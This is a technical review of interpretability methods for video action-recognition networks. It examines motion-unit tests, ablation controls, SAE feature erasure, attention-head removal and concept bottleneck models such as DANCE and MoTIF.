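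Adding clips in which the ball slows down from 2 to 1 to 0 solves the problem in the toy case. The counter gets −1/3 on those clips and averages zero overall, while the speed unit gets 1/3 on both kinds of clip. The real set mixes many motions, but the calculation that made the five properties unrelated to each other did not require them to be unrelated to the frame number. If the average acceleration over all 3,000 clips varies between time steps, a counter can covary with acceleration.

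This might explain why the test flagged so many units for acceleration, which is the strangest result in the table. In layer 2 of the fine-tuned VideoMAE, it flagged 499 units for acceleration but only one for speed and two for horizontal velocity. It would be odd for a network to represent changes in velocity in so many units of an early layer, but velocity itself in almost none. Acceleration is defined as the next velocity minus the current one, so it has no natural value at the end of a clip. If the missing value were set to zero, for example, acceleration would be lower at the last time step in nearly every clip, and any unit with some information about the frame number could pass the test.

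Li and colleagues say they don't know why acceleration dominates. They argue that its dominance is probably not an artefact, because their test detected acceleration less easily than any other property in the artificial representation. But that representation contains no frame number, so we can't use this result to rule out frame number as the cause. The frame number explanation is a conjecture, and testing it on the rendered clips would quickly show whether it is right.

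Subtracting each property's average over all clips at each time step, before calculating the covariance, would remove the problem without new clips. Static features still average zero, and so do frame counters and features that combine the ball's position with the frame number. These combined features were one of the remaining explanations for the probes of Joseph and colleagues. A unit that measures speed would still pass, as long as the motions differ between clips.

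Unlike static features, units in an untrained network can depend on several frames. Suppose a unit with arbitrary weights sums the brightness at one point over the two frames of a token, counting white as 1 and grey as 0, and stays at zero unless the sum exceeds 1.5. It is active only if the ball covers that point in both frames, which happens more often when the ball moves slowly.

Li and colleagues report no results for networks with random weights, the control that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends for this kind of claim. Without that control, the 70.3% for VideoMAE can't be attributed to training. The jump in speed and velocity units after fine-tuning is better evidence of learning, because it compares two trained versions of the same architecture.

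### Why a flag does not name the motion

A unit flagged for speed may instead encode another motion property that varies with speed in these clips. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a second set of clips in which speed and acceleration had a correlation of 0.88. On that set, 45 of the 59 SAE features flagged for acceleration in the fine-tuned VideoMAE were also flagged for speed. Someone who saw only those numbers might conclude that the network represents the two properties together.

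Making the properties unrelated helps, but it can't identify the true one. Suppose the activations contain velocity *v* along a direction $d_v$ and acceleration *a* along a direction $d_a$. For any number α,

$$v\,d_v+a\,d_a=v\,(d_v+\alpha d_a)+(a-\alpha v)\,d_a$$

The activations are the same on both sides, but the direction paired with velocity is different. The direction that "encodes velocity" therefore depends on whether we list the other concept as acceleration or as acceleration minus some multiple of velocity, and we can't use the network's behaviour to choose between the two lists.

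No set of clips can remove all the competing properties at once either. Li and colleagues prove that with *T* time steps, some other property always has a covariance with velocity of at least $(T-2)/(T-1)$ times the variance of velocity. For the eight time steps used here, this factor is 6/7. They conclude that this method does not give good grounds for claims about which motion a direction encodes.

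### Units the test would miss

Covariance only detects relations that mostly increase or mostly decrease. A unit that responds more to balls moving at medium speed than to slow or fast ones can have zero covariance with speed.

The angle of movement is a particularly poor measure for this purpose. A unit that prefers leftward movement responds equally to 135 degrees (up and left) and −135 degrees (down and left), so the two cancel. A unit that responds in proportion to vertical velocity would normally covary with the angle, but the clips were chosen so that vertical velocity and angle are unrelated. The zero for direction in V-JEPA 2 therefore doesn't contradict Joseph and colleagues, who found that most feed-forward units at the end of the transition had a preferred direction. Those units are also in a much earlier layer, and in a different part of the layer.

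The test reads activations only at the token that contains the ball, so it would miss a unit that marks the place the ball has just left, or one that signals movement in the background tokens. It also can't find units for changes that these clips don't contain, such as rising brightness or a second moving object.

### From a ball to a human action

A unit that responds to the movement of a white disc may respond to something else when a person opens a drawer. Results from one kind of stimulus don't always carry over to another. *Better, But Not Sufficient* (2026) reports that decoders trained to read the direction of motion from video networks fell to chance when object appearance was removed from the videos, while decoders trained on recordings from a visual area of the macaque brain still worked. The test on balls could flag units that play no role in human actions and miss units that respond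 only to hands or bodies.

The general form of the theorem allows other stimuli, provided that whatever a static unit might respond to has the same distribution at every time step, independently of the motion property. A rendered person walking in place would meet this condition if each clip started at a random point of a repeating stride, because each pose would then be as likely in one frame as in any other. One could vary the pace or run the stride backwards, and test whether a unit's response covaries with the change.

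Most actions don't repeat like this. In a push, the hand approaches the object and then touches it, so a static unit for "hand touching object" would be more active late in nearly every clip, wherever the hand and the object start. Li and colleagues describe the same failure for two balls that share one random starting value, where a static unit for "balls close together" can pass the test. Independent starting positions solve the problem for the balls, but not for a hand and the object it pushes, because a hand that starts in an unrelated place and moves in an unrelated way isn't pushing anything.

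## Whether the network's decisions depend on the matched units

A unit can match an action, respond to motion and still have no effect on the network's output. Li and colleagues flagged 426 of the 768 units in TimeSformer's last layer as temporal, using the activation at the token that contains the ball. But TimeSformer computes its action scores from one extra token that doesn't correspond to any part of the picture, and the scores don't depend on the last layer's other tokens. The activations that passed the test therefore cannot affect which action the network returns. Researchers can rarely determine this from a network's wiring alone, so they usually have to change the activations and see what happens to the output.

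### From match to use

It is tempting to go straight from "this unit is labelled surfing" to "the network recognizes surfing with this unit". For unit 2025 in the network that Monfort and colleagues dissected, the full argument would be something like this, with an objection to each premise:

1. *The unit is active where people see surfing.* A unit can pass the IoU cut-off with about 95% of its active area outside surfing. Dissection also scored it on still frames, while the network classifies moving clips.
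2. *Such a unit helps to tell surfing from other actions.* The difficult cases are actions that resemble surfing. A unit that is equally active for surfing and kayaking separates both from typing, which is easy anyway, but doesn't separate them from each other.
3. *Training rewards correct answers, so the network has come to rely on the unit.* Training changes a weight only if this reduces the error. If other units already indicate surfing, there is little to gain from using one more. Some units may also be left over from earlier training on photographs.
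4. *The network therefore recognizes surfing because the unit detects surfing.* A unit can matter for a reason other than its label. Unit 2025 had the label "bubbly" until actions joined the list, and the network may use it to detect foam.

Removing a matched unit can show whether the network relies on it, but finding out what the network uses it for requires further tests.

### What ablation measures

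Ablation means removing a unit or direction from the computation and comparing the output with and without it. The simplest version sets the unit to zero at every place and time. For the last convolutional layer of a network like ResNet-50, one can work out the result by hand. The network averages each unit's activation over the clip and computes the score of action *k* as

$$s_k=b_k+\sum_j w_{kj}\,\bar a_j$$

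where $\bar a_j$ is the average activation of unit *j*, $w_{kj}$ is its weight for the action and $b_k$ is a constant. Setting unit *j* to zero lowers the score by $w_{kj}\bar a_j$.

Suppose a clip gets a score of 12.0 for "surfing" and 9.5 for "kayaking". Three units each have an average activation of 0.8, a weight of 2.0 for "surfing" and a weight of 0.5 for "kayaking". Removing one of them lowers the surfing score by 1.6 and the kayaking score by 0.4, so surfing's lead shrinks from 2.5 to 1.3. Removing a second leaves a lead of 0.1. The prediction changes to "kayaking" only when the third is removed. Someone who removed each unit separately, leaving the other two in place, and looked only at the predictions would wrongly conclude that none of the three matters.

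This is redundancy, and a network with an average of 8 to 14 units per matched action could have a lot of it. Two remedies are to remove units in groups and to record changes in the scores as well as the answers. Redundancy is harder to handle in earlier layers, because later layers can compensate for a missing unit in ways that a simple sum doesn't describe.

Zero is a normal value for a unit that is inactive most of the time, but a coordinate of a transformer token might vary between 8 and 12. Setting it to zero then gives the later layers an input that no video produces, and a drop in accuracy may only show that the network handles such inputs badly. *Mean ablation* instead sets the unit to its average over many clips, in this case about 10. This removes the information that distinguishes one clip from another but keeps the usual level. However, the average can also be a value the unit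 never takes, such as 5 for a unit that is at 0 in half the clips and at 10 in the other half. Copying the unit's value from another randomly chosen clip avoids this problem, though the combination with the other units' values may still be one that never occurs.

For directions, the equivalent is to erase a span. If the columns of *Q* are unit-length vectors at right angles to each other that together cover the directions in question, the new activation is

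$$x'=x-QQ^{\top}x$$

In the two-unit layer used earlier to explain mixed units, a hand gives the activations (1, 1), a cup gives (1, −1) and both together give (2, 0). Erasing the cup's direction turns (2, 0) into (1, 1), the activations for a hand alone. Setting the first unit to zero turns (2, 0) into (0, 0), which removes the hand too. The hand and cup directions are at right angles, but the directions for real concepts usually aren't, so erasing one also removes part of the others.

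### Controls

Removing almost any units from a network does some damage, so the damage from removing the matched units has to be compared with the damage from removing the same number of other units, chosen at random. The comparison needs several random draws, because some draws include important units.

Random units can also be too weak a control. Many units, and even more SAE features, are inactive in most clips, and setting an inactive unit to zero changes nothing. A fairer control uses units that are about as active as the removed ones in the same clips. When a span is erased, the control should remove a similar share of the variation in the activations. Erasing 100 of 768 dimensions (13%) might remove 2% of the variation or 50%, depending on which dimensions are erased.

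The effect on other classes is just as important. If removing the surfing units lowers accuracy on every action equally, that is little evidence that they matter specifically for surfing. The test should also count how often the network mislabels other clips as surfing. A network that labeled every clip "surfing" would be right on all surfing clips, so accuracy on those clips can improve while the network gets worse overall.

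None of these controls shows that the unit's label describes its role. One could test this by removing unit 2025 and comparing how well the network recognizes surfing clips with plenty of white water and clips on a smooth wave. If recognition drops only for the clips with white water, the network uses the unit as a foam detector.

### The dispute over selective units in image networks

Researchers had already argued about whether labelled units matter before anyone removed units from video networks. In 2018, Morcos and colleagues removed single units from image networks and compared the damage with each unit's *class selectivity*:

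$$\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average for all other classes. A unit that responds equally to all classes scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1. Selectivity was a poor predictor of how much overall accuracy fell. For example, a unit that responded only to cats was no more likely to affect accuracy much than one with no obvious meaning.

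Zhou, Bau and colleagues replied in the same year. They confirmed the result for overall accuracy, but found that removing one unit could clearly reduce accuracy on particular classes, and that the unit's selectivity predicted this loss well. The two results are compatible because a large loss on one class barely changes the average. If removing a unit lowers accuracy on one of 313 actions from 80% to 40%, overall accuracy falls by only 0.13 percentage points.

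Bau and colleagues (2020) gave a stronger demonstration with a network that recognizes places. For each type of place, they identified the 20 of 512 units that mattered most. Removing those 20 reduced the network's accuracy at recognizing that type of place almost to chance, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only a few percentage points. So a small group of units can account for most of a decision even if no single unit is essential.

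Also in 2020, Leavitt and Morcos instead changed selectivity during training by adding a loss term that rewards or penalizes it. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, they could reduce selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy, and almost to zero with a loss of about 2%. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy. This is good evidence that networks don't need selective units to perform well. It doesn't show that an ordinary network doesn't depend on the ones it has, since a network trained without them can learn another solution. Similarly, the StaticDropout experiments on SSv2 greatly increased the share of dynamic units with hardly any change in accuracy.

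The dispute is a reason to measure the loss for each class and to remove action units in small groups. Its results don't carry over directly to action units, because class selectivity concerns the categories a network was trained on, whereas a unit's match with an annotated concept also depends on where in the image the unit is active.

### The highway and the carpet

To see which actions the unit labelled "highway" supports, Monfort and colleagues set it to 1 and set all other units and the constants to 0. The highest-scoring actions were hitchhiking, towing, swerving, riding and driving, which all make sense near a highway.

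With everything else at zero, the formula for the score becomes

$$s_k=w_{k,\text{highway}}$$

The result is therefore a ranking of the unit's weights, which one could get without running the network. It shows that activity in this unit would raise the score for "towing", but not whether the unit affects how the network classifies a real video. No real clip produces a 1 in one unit and zeros everywhere else. The unit's contribution on a real clip also depends on its activation, and can be outweighed by those of the 2,047 other units. Testing whether the network uses the highway to recognize driving would require removing the unit while the network classifies real clips of driving, both on highways and on other roads.

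Wijaya and Loy (2021) came closer to testing this in *Interpreting models for video action recognition*, a student project at Nanyang Technological University. They dissected a network trained on UCF101, then removed units and measured how accuracy changed for each action. They concluded that the network relies on conspicuous objects or cues, such as a carpet for the class "baby crawling".

The design is good because it combines labelling units with removing them and examines each class separately. The conclusion is also plausible, since Monfort and colleagues found "crawling" associated with babies in another network. But it depends on the unit's label being accurate. A unit labelled "carpet" may respond to floors in general, or to the low camera position that people use to film babies. Clips of babies crawling on grass or tiles would be a more direct test. If the network relies on carpet,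 its accuracy should be lower on those clips, and removing the carpet unit should make less difference.

### Ten features and a probe

Dokme and Vishwanath removed SAE features instead of units. They trained a linear probe to predict SSv2 actions from the features, set the features with the largest weights to zero, and tested the probe without retraining it. As a control, they removed the same number of random features. The table gives the probe's accuracy for the standard SAE and for the version trained to keep features steady from frame to frame.

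| Features removed | Standard SAE, largest weights | Standard SAE, random | Steadier SAE, largest weights | Steadier SAE, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.1% | 19.1% | 20.2% | 20.2% |
| 10 | 18.1% | 19.2% | 10.9% | 20.4% |
| 50 | 16.3% | 19.2% | 13.4% | 20.1% |
| 100 | 17.4% | 19.2% | 16.1% | 19.9% |
| 500 | 17.3% | 18.7% | 14.1% | 17.4% |

Removing 10 of the steadier SAE's 6,144 features nearly halves the accuracy, while removing 10 random ones has no effect. Dokme and Vishwanath conclude that this kind of training concentrates the probe's predictive signal in a few identifiable features.

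The result is about the probe, because the features come from DINOv2, an image network that has no action classifier and so makes no original decision about actions to test. The features were chosen by their weight in the probe, so removing them is likely to change its output whatever they mean. The experiment shows how unevenly the probe spreads its weights, and random features with smaller weights are a weak control for that. Dokme and Vishwanath also used the version of each SAE that was most sensitive to ablation, so the largest drops are probably not typical.

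It is also odd that removing 50 features did less damage than removing 10, and removing 100 did even less. Dokme and Vishwanath attribute such recoveries to interactions between features with positive and negative weights. Suppose two features are active in every clip, one adding 3 to the score for "pushing" and the other subtracting 3. Removing only the first makes every score 3 too low, so the probe misses many pushes. Removing the second as well corrects the scores. The loss came only from leaving the second feature's subtraction with nothing to offset it, since the two features contained no information about which clips show pushing.

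Part of the 9.3-point drop may come from setting features to zero that are active in nearly every clip, which would shift the scores for all clips in the same way. A training method that rewards features for staying active may well produce some like this, for instance a feature for a table. Mean ablation would be an easy way to check, since it keeps each feature's average activation and removes only the variation between clips.

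### Erasing temporal features

Li and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether video networks depend on motion features. They took the SAE features that had passed their moving-ball test, erased the span of those features' directions from every token, and measured accuracy on 1,740 SSv2 videos, ten per class. The SAE supplied only the directions, so errors in reconstructing the activations could not affect the result.

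They also erased other groups of features for comparison. The static group contained features that responded to the ball but barely covaried with its motion, and the intermediate group contained features between the static and temporal ones. They drew the random group from all unflagged features, including those that never responded to the ball, and averaged its results over three draws.

| Network | Temporal features | Nothing erased | Temporal erased | Intermediate erased | Static erased | Random erased |
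|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMAE, fine-tuned | 109 | 62.9% | 57.2% | 59.5% | 60.2% | 60.2% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 62 | 68.1% | 57.8% | 55.8% | 54.0% | 56.2% |
| TimeSformer | 16 | 49.5% | 46.0% | 43.7% | 45.5% | 49.0% |

Only the fine-tuned VideoMAE behaves as one would expect if motion features were especially important for SSv2. Erasing them cost 5.7 points, compared with 2.7 for static or random features. The difference of 3 points corresponds to about 52 videos. In V-JEPA 2, erasing temporal features did the least damage of all four groups. In TimeSformer, it did about as much damage as erasing static features and less than erasing intermediate ones. (The TimeSformer features come from the second-to-last layer.)

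In V-JEPA 2, erasing motion features lowered accuracy by more than 10 points, but erasing random features lowered it by almost 12. Without the controls, the first drop would have looked like strong evidence that the network's decisions depend on motion features.

Li and colleagues caution that their test may have missed important temporal features and that the SAE may have found poor directions. They also note that the classifier can infer movement by combining static features from different frames, and that DINOv2 can perform respectably on SSv2 this way. V-JEPA 2 could therefore still depend heavily on movement even though erasing static features did more damage, because it may use those features to track where things are.

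The groups being compared may differ in how much of the activations they remove. The static group seems to be a single selection, so we can't tell how much its result would vary with a different selection. Some of the flagged features may have only a little temporal content.

Overall accuracy on SSv2 is also a coarse measure, because a network can identify some classes fairly well from a single frame, and drops in accuracy on those classes have little to do with motion. Testing pairs such as pushing something from left to right and from right to left would be more informative. If the erased features represent direction, the network should start to confuse the two classes but still recognize that something is being pushed. A finer measure may not change the result, however, since further interventions by Li and colleagues also failed to show that temporal features matter more than others for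 tasks that require temporal information.

### Removing attention heads

Kowal and colleagues checked their importance ranking of concepts by removing concepts one after another. In VideoMAE, accuracy on ten SSv2 classes fell much faster when they removed the most important concepts first than when they removed concepts in random order. When they removed the least important concepts first, accuracy rose until about 70% of the concepts were gone.

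They also used the ranking to remove whole attention heads. They used the training videos to rank VideoMAE's heads by their effect on six classes in which something spills or overflows, then tested the result on validation videos.

| Heads removed | Accuracy on the six classes | Billions of operations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1% | 180.5 |
| 33% | 41.4% | 121.5 |
| 50% | 37.8% | 91.1 |

The network evidently recognizes spills just as well without half of its heads. Kowal and colleagues suggest that the removed concepts are irrelevant to the target class. But the improvement could also come from damage to the competing classes. If the removed heads help identify ordinary pouring, a network without them will mistake fewer spills for pouring, and probably more pouring for spills. Accuracy on the remaining 168 classes would show whether this happened. Removing the same number of randomly chosen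 heads would show how much of the result depends on the ranking.

These experiments show that the ranking is related to performance, but not that the concepts matter because of what they seem to represent. To remove a concept, Kowal and colleagues set the activations to zero at all the places and times it covers. If a concept covers a cup until it drops, this also deletes any information in those activations about the cup's colour, size or position. The experiments therefore measure the importance of a region in space and time, rather than of a direction in the activations there. Some important regions have no obvious connection with the action. For example, the third most important concept for "dropping something into something" was a region that stayed in the same part of the picture throughout the clip.

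### Networks that have to decide through named concepts

Researchers can also build a network that has to use certain concepts, instead of testing afterwards whether it does. A *concept bottleneck* network first computes a score for each concept on a list and then predicts the action from these scores alone. Two such networks for video, DANCE and MoTIF, appeared in 2025.

#### DANCE

DANCE, the classifier in *Disentangled Concepts Speak Louder Than Words*, takes the list of numbers *x* that a fixed video network produces for a clip and computes

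$$z=W_Cx,\qquad s=W_Az$$

where *z* contains one number per concept and *s* one score per action. Its motion concepts are clusters of short pose sequences. For the objects and scenes, the language model GPT-4o lists what usually appears with each action, and a vision-language model estimates how well each item fits each training clip. These estimates serve as labels for training $W_C$. After that, $W_C$ stays fixed and training adjusts $W_A$, with a penalty that keeps most of its weights small or at zero.

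A concept's contribution to an action's score is its value in *z* times its weight in $W_A$. Since the contributions add up to the score, a user can see which concepts produced the answer. In one example, the network classified a cricket shot as "table tennis shot", largely because of the scene concept "table tennis club". Setting that concept to zero corrected the answer.

The motion concepts in DANCE respond to temporal order in at least one case. When a clip of someone bowing was played backwards, DANCE classified it as "burpee", and a standing-up movement was one of the main concepts behind that prediction. A static concept averaged over the clip could not distinguish the two directions. But one clip is weak evidence about the motion concepts in general, and a concept that tracks order may still depend on scenery too.

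#### MoTIF

*Concepts in Motion* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) describes MoTIF, which divides a video into short windows and scores each one for concepts using models that match images with text. The concepts are words that GPT-5 lists for each dataset, such as "bow", "mount" and "shoot". A word's score is its cosine similarity to the window, which is usually represented by one randomly chosen frame.

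MoTIF then applies attention separately to each concept, so that the score for "bow" in one window can depend on the scores for "bow" in other windows but not on those for "shoot". Ordinary attention would mix the concepts, and the names would no longer describe what each number contains. Finally, a weighted sum of the concepts gives the action scores for each window, and the network pools these over the video with

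$$s_k=\frac{1}{\tau}\log\sum_t e^{\tau s_{k,t}}$$

where $s_{k,t}$ is the score of action *k* in window *t*. A large τ gives the windows with the highest scores more influence.

#### What the bottleneck costs

The table compares each network with a classifier that uses the same kind of underlying features but no named concepts. For DANCE, this classifier is the baseline without interpretability from the DANCE paper. For MoTIF, it is a linear probe on features averaged over the video. MoTIF and the probe both use the strongest of the five underlying models that Knab and colleagues tested.

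| Network | Dataset | Without named concepts | With named concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DANCE | KTH | 89.7% | 91.1% |
| DANCE | Penn Action | 97.8% | 98.1% |
| DANCE | HAA-100 | 73.5% | 70.7% |
| DANCE | UCF101 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| MoTIF | Breakfast | 72.9% | 83.6% |
| MoTIF | HMDB51 | 74.4% | 79.6% |
| MoTIF | UCF101 | 94.5% | 95.4% |
| MoTIF | SSv2 | 25.5% | 30.0% |

DANCE loses at most 2.8 points. Unlike SSv2, none of DANCE's four datasets has templates that differ only in the direction of a movement, so the loss might be larger where motion matters more.

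MoTIF outperforms its baseline on every dataset, but that baseline is a linear probe on averaged features, which is easy to beat, especially on the long videos in Breakfast. Knab and colleagues acknowledge that MoTIF performs worse than the best networks without named concepts, particularly on SSv2. The fine-tuned VideoMAE that Li and colleagues tested reached 62.9% accuracy on their sample of SSv2, about twice MoTIF's accuracy.

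#### Do the names carry the decision?

In a bottleneck network, the decision depends on the concept scores by design. Knab and colleagues confirmed this for MoTIF by setting the most influential concepts to zero. Zeroing one concept left 31.4% of the network's answers unchanged on HMDB51 and 51.4% on Breakfast. Zeroing four left 1.2% and 3.9% unchanged. They report no control with randomly chosen concepts, but the size of the effect makes it fairly clear that a few concepts decide most answers.

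It is less clear that these scores contain only what their names describe. In DANCE, the two steps combine into one:

$$s=W_AW_Cx$$

If there are at least as many independent concepts as numbers in *x*, for any linear classifier *U* there is a $W_A$ for which $W_AW_C=U$. The bottleneck could then reproduce a classifier trained without any concepts, however the rows of $W_C$ are named. The penalty on $W_A$ makes this harder but doesn't rule out smaller leaks, such as a motion concept that also carries information about the scenery.

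High accuracy is not evidence that the concept names are right. On UCF101, three bottleneck networks with other concept lists reached between 83.7% and 86.8%, close to DANCE's 87.5%. Knab and colleagues also found that switching among five word lists from GPT-5 changed MoTIF's accuracy only moderately. All of these lists were meant to fit the videos, so a better control would train the same network with the concept labels shuffled between clips, or with words unrelated to the actions. If accuracy stayed about the same, the names would explain little of it.

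DANCE often failed to recognize volleyball spiking in UCF101 test videos with altered backgrounds. A suitable motion concept was active, which suggests that the concept didn't depend entirely on the original background. But its weight for the action was zero, so the network didn't use it to recognize spiking. Raising the weight to 1 corrected 98 answers and caused one new error. The zero weight is easy to see in DANCE, but the same problem could go unnoticed in an ordinary network.

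The published examples suggest that many of MoTIF's decisions depend on objects. "Bread" and "bagel" are the main concepts for making a sandwich, "paddle" and "kayak" for kayaking, and "bow" for shooting a bow. Concepts that name movements don't weaken this conclusion much. If a window's score comes from a single frame, the score for "shoot" measures how much that frame looks like a picture of shooting.

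The attention between windows does not appear to add information about order, because the equations that Knab and colleagues give contain no term for a window's position in the video. Rearranging the windows therefore only rearranges their scores, and the pooled result stays the same. Unless the network gets information about position in some other way, it must give a video the same answer when the windows run in reverse. This would help explain its low accuracy on SSv2, and one could check it by reversing the order of the windows in the test videos.
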